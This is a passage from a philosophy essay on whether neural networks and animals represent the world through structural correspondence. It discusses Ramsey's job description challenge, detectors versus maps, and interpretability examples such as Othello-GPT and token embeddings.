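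Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to represent the world. A system that takes in pixels may still represent only patterns of pixels, unless its training selected states that carry information about the things in the picture. Suppose a system learns to match photographs with captions, and one photograph shows a wax apple captioned "an apple". Training rewards the system for matching the two, so success depends on the captions people write rather than on whether the object is a fruit. Images do make the causal link to the world more direct, because light from real apples produced most photographs of apples, but images alone don't change what training rewards.

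Connecting a language model to a robot does not necessarily change the history of the model's internal states. Williams mentions SayCan, a robot system from 2022. Its language model breaks a request for help with a spilled drink into steps, such as finding a sponge and picking it up, which the robot then carries out. If the results never affect the language model's weights, its internal states have the same history as they had before it was connected to the robot.

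According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, more recent systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series are different. Developers train them on combinations of images, language, movements and the positions of the robot's own parts. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this training preserves some of the systems' inner states because those states help the robot bring about the right result in the world. Whether they are right seems to depend on what the training rewards. Rewarding a robot when a cup ends up on the shelf ties success to a result in the world, but rewarding it for copying a recorded movement ties success to matching the record, much as pretraining ties a language model's success to matching a text.

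Tool use raises the question of which parts of a system are the vehicles of representation. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, a system that can search the web might find the announcement and answer "Kraków", although its weights alone would still make "Warsaw" the more likely answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in such systems belongs to the language model, to one component that does the planning, or to the whole system as it runs. Here the correct answer depends on the retrieved page and the activations it produced, so those are the natural places to look for the vehicles. But the page is still text, so searching gives the system more recent text without giving it any other kind of contact with Poland.

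Training on outcomes probably makes a bigger difference. In 2020, Bender and Koller conceded that a collection of computer programs might contain more than form, because it includes unit tests, which specify the output that code should give for a certain input. But they added that a learner would need some way to identify and interpret the tests. Developers can now provide this by running the tests on programs that a model writes and training the model on the results. A program that fails its tests then gets no reward, even if it would have looked right to a human rater. The reward depends on what the program does, but only for the inputs in the tests, so a program that simply stores the expected answers would also pass.

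Some of the outcomes used to train a model depend only on text. Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw, and developers scored answers about capitals against a list compiled before the move. Training would still reward "Warsaw". But a system that books train journeys, and is rewarded only when the passenger reaches the right city, would lose rewards if it relied on the outdated list.

Systems that act would also make Williams's experiment more decisive. Researchers could let a system explore a simulated town in which the station is across the river from where its training texts place it. They could then adjust its activations to match either the simulated town or the written description, and count how often it reaches the station. The written description gives the wrong route, so making it more complicated will not make it fit as well as the facts. If the system reaches the station more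 often when its activations match the town more closely, but less often when they match the description, its success depends on a match with the town.

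## Can a network represent without structural correspondence?

The direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge affects what the model writes, regardless of how it relates to other directions. If the direction represents the bridge, a network can represent something without using any relation among its vehicles.

Moderate structuralists can accept this. They treat structural correspondence as one source of content among several, so a state could also represent something just by responding to it reliably. Strong structuralists hold that only structural correspondence can give a state its content, so they have to argue that the direction for the bridge represents nothing, or that it gets its content from a correspondence after all.

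### The job description challenge

The philosopher William Ramsey gave the best-known reason for denying that detectors represent. In *Demands on a representational theory*, the first chapter of *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he compares inner representations with the celestial spheres of ancient astronomy. In Ptolemy's system, solid spheres kept the stars in place as they circled the Earth. Copernicus explained the stars' apparent motion by the Earth's rotation, so he no longer needed their sphere, but he kept it. Ramsey thinks cognitive scientists have done much the same with representations. In classical theories, which hold that the mind processes symbols like a computer, representations do help explain how the mind works. Connectionists and others kept the word, in his view, but mostly apply it to states that play a different role.

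Ramsey complains that "representation" is used so loosely that it often means little more than an inner state that has effects. To illustrate, he asks what a theory that explained a mental capacity without representations would look like. It would probably describe a mechanism with internal states that respond to particular inputs. But on one popular view, such states represent those inputs, so the theory would still count as representational.

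Ramsey therefore sets the "job description challenge": anyone who calls a state a representation must explain how it plays a recognisably representational role in the system. Maps meet the challenge because a walker can consult one in place of the ground, but Ramsey thinks detectors fail it. Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, give the example of a gun's firing pin. The pin's state varies reliably with the trigger's position, but the pin only passes on a push, and we gain nothing by adding that it represents the trigger. A nerve cell that fires when a certain stimulus is present may likewise be just one link in a chain of causes.

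Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski defended this contrast in 2017. They argued that the similarity between a map and its target is a cause of success. If a rat steers by an inner map, making the map more like the maze should help the rat, and making it less like the maze should hinder it. They also pointed out that the rat's brain seems to manipulate its map internally to plan a route, whereas a detector normally has to wait for its stimulus.

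### Is a detector a very small map?

Alex Morgan argued in 2014 that detectors "just are structural representations". Gregory Nirshberg and Lawrence Shapiro supported a similar conclusion in 2020 with an example that Maley discusses. A spring scale represents weight by the length of its spring. Suppose we replace the spring with one that stretches only in steps of one gram, then with one that stretches in steps of two grams, and so on. The scale becomes less precise, but a longer spring still means a heavier object. Eventually we reach a spring that makes a single jump, at 100 kg. The scale now only detects heavy objects, but we never removed the correspondence between length and weight. Nirshberg and Shapiro conclude that detectors and structural representations differ only in degree.

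Marco Facchin argued in 2021 that detectors can meet even a demanding definition. Lee and Calder describe his reasoning about a thermostat, which contains a metal strip that changes shape with the temperature. The order of the strip's states over time matches the order of the temperatures over time, and the thermostat depends on this match. Facchin added that engineers could make some detectors work without their stimulus and register their own errors. (According to Maley, Facchin has since withdrawn his claims of 2021 because they ran together different types of structural representation.)

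Artiga thinks the two sides misunderstand each other because they disagree about what it means to use a structure. The cell in the cricket's ear, his example described earlier, is a structural representation under a loose definition, but not under one that requires the cricket to use the relation between the cell's two states.

Artiga applies a version of Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's test. Suppose we inject the cricket with a substance that makes the cell fire 100 times faster when on than when off, instead of 50. As long as each state still occurs with the right sound and has the same effect on the cricket's muscles, the cricket escapes as often as before. The ratio of the firing rates therefore makes no difference to its success.

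Artiga extends the argument to a cell that fires faster as the light gets brighter. We can describe the mechanism as a list that matches each firing rate with a brightness and an effect. If we randomly gave each brightness a new firing rate but kept the effect of each brightness the same, the animal would manage just as well. He infers that the relations among the rates play no part in the animal's success.

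This is less convincing than the cricket case, because we would have to rebuild whatever responds to the cell to keep the effects the same. Suppose an animal's pupil narrows in proportion to the firing rate. If we shuffled the rates and changed nothing else, the pupil would narrow in dim light and open in bright light. The order of the rates lets one simple connection handle every level of brightness. Shea would call these states organised but agree with Artiga that they are not structural representations, since nothing in the animal compares one rate with another.

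### Four stricter definitions

Artiga tightens the loose definition in four steps. Each step keeps the earlier conditions and adds a new one.

| Added condition | Mechanism that meets it | Mechanism it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| The system uses relations among vehicles as well as the vehicles | A bee's learned link between a colour and nectar | The cricket's cell |
| Some part of the system is sensitive to the relation | Synchronised firing that marks features as belonging to one object | The bee's learned link |
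| The system performs a variety of mathematical operations on the vehicles | A comparison between a remembered view and the current one | Synchronised firing |
| The system can work offline, without current input | A rat's planning of a route, if it uses place cells as Shea thinks | The comparison of views |

A bee that has learned to look for nectar in yellow flowers has a connection between two inner states, one for the colour and one for the food, which matches a stable connection in the world. Artiga compares bees that live beside a field of sunflowers with bees in a garden where a child has painted every flower pink. The garden bees learn to link pink with nectar, but when the paint disappears, that link no longer helps them find food. So the bees' success depends on how well the relation between their inner states matches the relation between colour and nectar in the world.

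But the bee's mechanism may be only two detectors joined together. Artiga suggests that if it counts as a structural representation, perhaps any computation does, because a useful step from one state to another usually mirrors some relation between the things the states stand for. Requiring that a system use relations therefore excludes the cricket's cell but doesn't distinguish maps from simple combinations of detectors.

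Shea requires the system to be sensitive to the relation, so a further part of the system must respond to it. The bee probably has no such part. Artiga's example of a mechanism that has one is a proposed solution to the binding problem. When someone sees a yellow circle and a green square, different parts of her brain process colour and shape, so the brain has to keep track of which colour goes with which shape. On one hypothesis, the cells for *yellow* and *round* fire in synchrony, and other cells detect this. The synchrony then corresponds to the fact that the two features belong to one object.

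In this mechanism, the relation always represents the same thing. The psychologist Randy Gallistel, who prefers richer structures, compares the simplest kind of number code to the shirt numbers of a football team. If the player who scored and the player who committed a foul have the same number, they are the same player, but adding or ordering the numbers would be meaningless. A bee returning to food may do something richer. It seems to store a snapshot of the scene around the food and then move to reduce the difference between the snapshot and what it sees. Researchers disagree about how it calculates the difference, and their models include averaging, subtracting vectors and taking ratios of brightness.

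The bee still needs a current view to compare with the snapshot. A rat whose place cells fire in sequence before it moves can consider a route without perceiving it, so it meets the condition of offline use as well.

Artiga objects that these stricter conditions separate the rat from the cricket only by adding properties that are plausible marks of representation in their own right. For instance, some theorists think that every representation needs something to receive and use it, which is close to requiring sensitivity. Offline use is the clearest case, since the ability to deal with absent things is among the best reasons for calling any state a representation. Because the cricket has the correspondence too, Artiga argues that a property found only in the rat is more likely to explain why the rat is the better example.

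He also doubts that the four conditions belong together, since a system can meet one without the others. The internal clock that regulates an animal's day, for example, can be seen as a detector of the time of day, yet it keeps working for several days without daylight. If the conditions do not tend to occur together, the strictest definition may describe an arbitrary collection of properties rather than a natural kind.

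The argument about the rat and the cricket has a weakness. A working car and a car with a broken engine may both have fuel, but it doesn't follow that fuel has nothing to do with running. If a rat activated its place cells offline in an order unrelated to the layout of the box, this would not help it find food, so offline activity is useful to the rat because of the correspondence. Artiga accepts that the correspondence contributes to the rat's success and doubts only that it helps to make the rat's states representations. But for Shea, what a state represents depends on how it explains success, so whatever contributes to the explanation can also contribute to the content.

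### What the choice of definition decides

On the loose definition, correspondence is necessary for representation, but only because it is nearly impossible to avoid. Suppose a device has four inner states, one for each of the four towns. Let V be the relation *is a different state from*, and let H be the relation *is a different town from*. If f pairs the states with the towns one to one, V corresponds perfectly to H, whatever the states are like. Any code that gives each thing exactly one vehicle, and different things different vehicles, has this kind of structural correspondence. A device that needs to treat the towns differently will also depend on this correspondence. So the claim that representation requires structural correspondence in this sense means little more than that a system must have different states for the things it tells apart.

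The claim is informative on any of the four stricter definitions, because many useful states don't meet them. But whether it is true then depends on whether those states represent anything. The cricket's cell would refute strong structuralism if it represents a bat, but not if it merely reacts to ultrasound. A strong structuralist can't settle this by pointing out that the cricket doesn't use a relation, because her opponent accepts that and still thinks the cell represents the bat.

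Some facts about the cricket favour her opponent. The cell's response to ultrasound helps explain why the cricket escapes, and natural selection presumably preserved the response for that reason. If ultrasound from a machine sets off the cell, the cricket flees from nothing, and it is natural to call this a mistake. Shea, a moderate structuralist, can accept all of this because he allows both exploited correlations and exploited structural correspondences to fix content.

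### Which structures count?

Another way to avoid triviality is to accept Maley's claim that structural representation is the same thing as analog representation. In an analog representation, one magnitude represents another and preserves its order, as the height of the liquid in a thermometer does for temperature. Suppose a thermometer represented 0 °C by a column of 12 cm, 1 °C by 44 cm and 2 °C by 5 cm. We could invent a relation among the heights that matches the order of the temperatures, but the heights would not be in order of size. For Maley, such a thermometer might represent temperature, but not structurally. His account also excludes the relation *is a different state from*, because that relation does not order states by magnitude.

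Maley applies this to detectors with the example of a supermarket conveyor belt that has to stop when an item reaches the end. One sensor shines a beam across the belt and responds when something blocks it. Another measures the distance to the nearest item and responds when the distance falls below a threshold. Both have only two states, but Maley counts only the distance sensor as a structural representation, at very low resolution. It could be given ten states for ten distances, but the beam sensor detects whether an item is present, which isn't a matter of degree. So Nirshberg and Shapiro are right about some detectors, such as their scale, but not about all of them.

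The boundary is clear but has an odd consequence. Two sensors could switch on and off at the same moments and have the same effect on the belt, yet only one would be a structural representation, because of what an engineer could have built instead. The example is also less clear-cut than it looks, because a light-beam sensor has to measure how much light arrives and so could in principle distinguish a partly blocked beam from a fully blocked one. Maley could reply that such a sensor would represent how much of the beam is blocked, rather than whether an item is present. But then we have to settle what the sensor represents before we can say whether it is structural.

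Maley does not offer his account as a theory of what makes something a representation. His example is a statue of Nikola Tesla in his office, whose temperature probably rises and falls with the air temperature but does not represent it. He also does not deny that other kinds of representation exist, such as the digits of a digital thermometer. His view therefore fits moderate structuralism.

Maley also wants to keep representations separate from the operations a system performs on them. A simple wind gauge and the Norden bombsight, an aiming device for bomber aircraft, both represent wind speed by a magnitude. The gauge counts rotations and keeps an average, while the bombsight uses thousands of moving parts to calculate when to release the bombs. On his view, richness describes the calculation and should not be part of the definition of structural representation. The same could apply to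 offline use. This would answer Artiga's complaint that the strict definition mixes unrelated properties, but not Ramsey's challenge, because that concerns what the system does with its states.

### Repairing the account

Lee and Calder try to meet the challenge with four conditions. They hold that a component of a system is a representation if it corresponds structurally to something that matters for a task, guides the system's actions through this correspondence, can be used when that thing is absent, and allows the system to detect a mismatch. They do not claim that every representation must meet these conditions. They compare calling such a component a representation to calling the heart a pump, which is reasonable because the heart moves fluid by mechanical action, as ordinary pumps do.

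They suggest three replies to Facchin's claim that some detectors meet the four conditions:

- There may be a fifth condition that maps meet and detectors do not. Lee and Calder concede that nobody has proposed a good candidate.
- The conditions may need more detail. A map of a whole environment has a much richer correspondence than a thermostat, so representation could be a matter of degree, with unclear cases in between.
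- A structuralist can simply accept that a detector that meets all four conditions is a representation. Most detectors, such as a single cell that fires at a stimulus, would still fail.

A moderate structuralist can accept some detectors as representations with little change to her view, since she never claimed that only maps represent. A strong structuralist could accept them too, because they meet the condition of structural correspondence. But she can't accept a state that has content without structural correspondence, and Lee and Calder's conditions allow for such states.

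### Explaining behaviour without content

Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Daniel Hutto raise a more radical objection in *Similarity-Based Cognition*. They agree that similarities between the brain and the world can help explain intelligent behaviour, but they deny that these similarities give brain states any content. They interpret the job description challenge as requiring both that a state has content and that it affects behaviour because of that content.

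They reconstruct the usual argument for content roughly as follows. An inner structure can match its target more or less accurately, so it has accuracy conditions, and anything with accuracy conditions has content. They reply that two things can be more or less alike without either being right or wrong about the other. For example, if someone works out the Moon's position from the height of the tide and makes a mistake, her judgement is false, but the tide has not misrepresented the Moon.

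Their other example is a system that has to open a lock with one of several keys. It tries a key, treats resistance as a signal to try the next one, and stops when a key turns. The system succeeds because one key's shape fits the lock, and it even corrects its own failures, but no part of it has to represent the lock or the mismatch.

Lee and Calder agree that similarity alone isn't enough for content. They say content depends on the role of the similar structure in a task. We can explain a tourist's success in getting around London by the accuracy of her Underground map, and we can explain a rat's success in a maze the same way if that success depends on how well the rat's inner map matches the maze. If someone insists that only people can give things content, Lee and Calder offer to call what the rat has "schmontent" instead, which wouldn't change anything that scientists want to explain.

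The keys are a harder case for this answer than the tides. The system has a task, its success depends on how well one shape matches another, and it detects mismatches. Of Lee and Calder's four conditions, it seems to fail only the one about absence, because a key works only when it is in the lock. Suppose instead that the system carried a mould of the lock and tested each key against the mould before travelling to the door. We would then naturally say that a badly made mould misrepresents the lock. This supports Lee and Calder's claim that their conditions are enough for something like content, but it also supports Artiga's suspicion that use in a thing's absence explains much of what is usually credited to structure.

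Offline use is a hard condition to apply to a language model. The model always has text as its current input, so it is never offline in relation to text. But it almost never has direct input from the cities it writes about, so it is offline in relation to them nearly all the time.

### Codes that mirror nothing

Artificial networks offer clearer cases than crickets because researchers know exactly how the vehicles are built. Before a language model processes a text, a program replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. The number identifies the token, and the model uses it only to look up the token's vector in a table.

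We can prove that the order of the numbers makes no difference. Write a token's number as a one-hot code, a list with a 1 in the token's own position and 0 everywhere else. Let e be this list and E the table of vectors, so that the model receives the vector Ee. Now shuffle the numbering with P, and shuffle the table in the opposite way with P⁻¹. The model receives

(EP⁻¹)(Pe) = Ee,

which is the same vector as before. In many models, common tokens tend to have lower numbers than rare ones, so the order of the numbers corresponds roughly to the order of their frequencies. The shuffle destroys this correspondence without changing a single output.

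Token numbers are a weak counterexample to strong structuralism, however. Engineers assigned the numbers, so a strong structuralist can call them labels and say that the model's own representations begin with the vectors.

A one-hot code that a network learns for itself is a better test. A delivery robot could have four hidden units and be rewarded in training for dropping each parcel in the right town, until one unit is active in A, another in B, and so on for all four towns. As in the earlier layer with one unit for each town, nothing in the arrangement of the four patterns corresponds to the road. But when the unit for B is active, the robot unloads the parcels for B. If fog activates the unit for B while the robot is in A, it unloads the wrong parcels, and we would explain the failure by saying that it mistook A for B. The robot's states carry information, affect what it does and can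 be wrong, although their only structural match with the towns is the trivial one.

However, the robot could not work out which town is nearest to B from these four patterns alone, because a one-hot code can represent the towns but not the distances between them. The robot would need to store the answer separately, for instance in its weights.

Single directions in activation space are harder to classify. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses a simplified example based on Othello-GPT. Suppose one number in an activation vector is 1 when a certain square is black, 0 when it is blank and −1 when it is white. If changing the number from 1 to −1 makes the model predict moves as if the square were white, the model uses this number to keep track of the square. But the order of the three values does not appear to match anything on the board, since a blank square is not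 halfway between black and white in any sense that matters for the game.

But a model could use a relation among these values. Multiplying by −1 swaps black and white and leaves blank squares blank. If a later layer did this to switch from one player's point of view to the other's, a relation among the numbers would match a relation among the states of the square. The three values are the same whether or not a later layer uses them this way, so whether the code is structural depends on the later processing.

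The unit in Llama-2 7B that tracks release dates has higher values for later works. Whether this is a structural representation again depends on the definition. It is one on Maley's account, because a magnitude preserves the order of the dates, but on Shea's account it is only organised. Mallory, who thinks both single directions and relations between activations carry content, would not need to choose one format for the whole network.

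### Information, use and error

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has proposed criteria for representation in language models that do not include structural correspondence. Under these criteria, a pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the rest of the model uses that information, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Harding connects the information requirement with probes. An intervention can then help show whether the model uses the information.

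Grammatical number is a good test case for these criteria. After "I ate these", a language model should assign a higher probability to "apples" than to "apple". Goldstein and Levinstein suggest editing the activations for "these" so that a probe classifies it as singular, then checking whether "apple" becomes more likely. They cite studies that have used similar methods to find representations of grammatical number. The model's state can also be in error if the model sometimes treats a plural word as singular and continues with the wrong noun. *Singular* and *plural* have no structure to mirror beyond the difference between them, but that doesn't seem to be a good reason to deny that the model represents number.

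The robot's states would also meet Harding's criteria. But information is as easy to find as structure, since the unit for B also carries information about the image of the town in the robot's camera. The criteria therefore need a further condition to determine whether the unit represents the town or its image. Shea would decide by asking which of them explains the robot's successful deliveries.

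To avoid choosing a theory of representation, Goldstein and Levinstein collect conditions from rival theories and argue that language models meet all of them.

| Condition | Part of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Inner states carry information about the world | Probes read the Othello board with an error of 1.7% |
| Inner states affect the output | Changing the board that a probe reads changes the predicted moves |
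| Inner states support ordinary patterns of reasoning | GPT-4 resembles people in judging whether an unusual object is a mop |
| Relations among inner states mirror relations in the world | Colour words have an arrangement similar to that of colours |
| A selective process shaped the inner states | Training keeps the weights that reduce error |

They conclude that language models have robust inner representations, though they leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires.

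If one state met all five conditions, supporters of every theory in the table would have reason to count it as a representation. But the evidence comes from different models. Probes and interventions worked on a small model trained on Othello, while the arrangement of colours was found in models where nobody showed that the similarities affect the output. The study of GPT-4 examined only its answers, and its researchers did not claim to have found a causal model inside it. So the survey makes it plausible that language models meet each condition somewhere, but it does not show that any one state meets them all.

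Some of the evidence about structure comes from behaviour rather than vehicles. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3 grids of zeros with a single 1 and asked it for the direction of the 1. After examples that covered only north and east, it could also name south and west. It adapted even when the researchers rotated the grids so that the usual words no longer fitted. This suggests that GPT-3 had learned how the directions are related and needed only a few links to the grid to place the rest. But the researchers did not examine activations, so their results don't show whether the relations among directions appear as relations among vehicles or as something more like a list.

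One network that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss changed from one method to the other during training. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained it on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. At first it memorised the examples, but later it placed the numbers on a circle and added them by moving around it. A hundred numbers make 10,000 ordered pairs, and memorising the sums of some pairs gives a network no basis for working out the rest. With the circle it can work out every sum, because the relations among the hundred positions determine them all.
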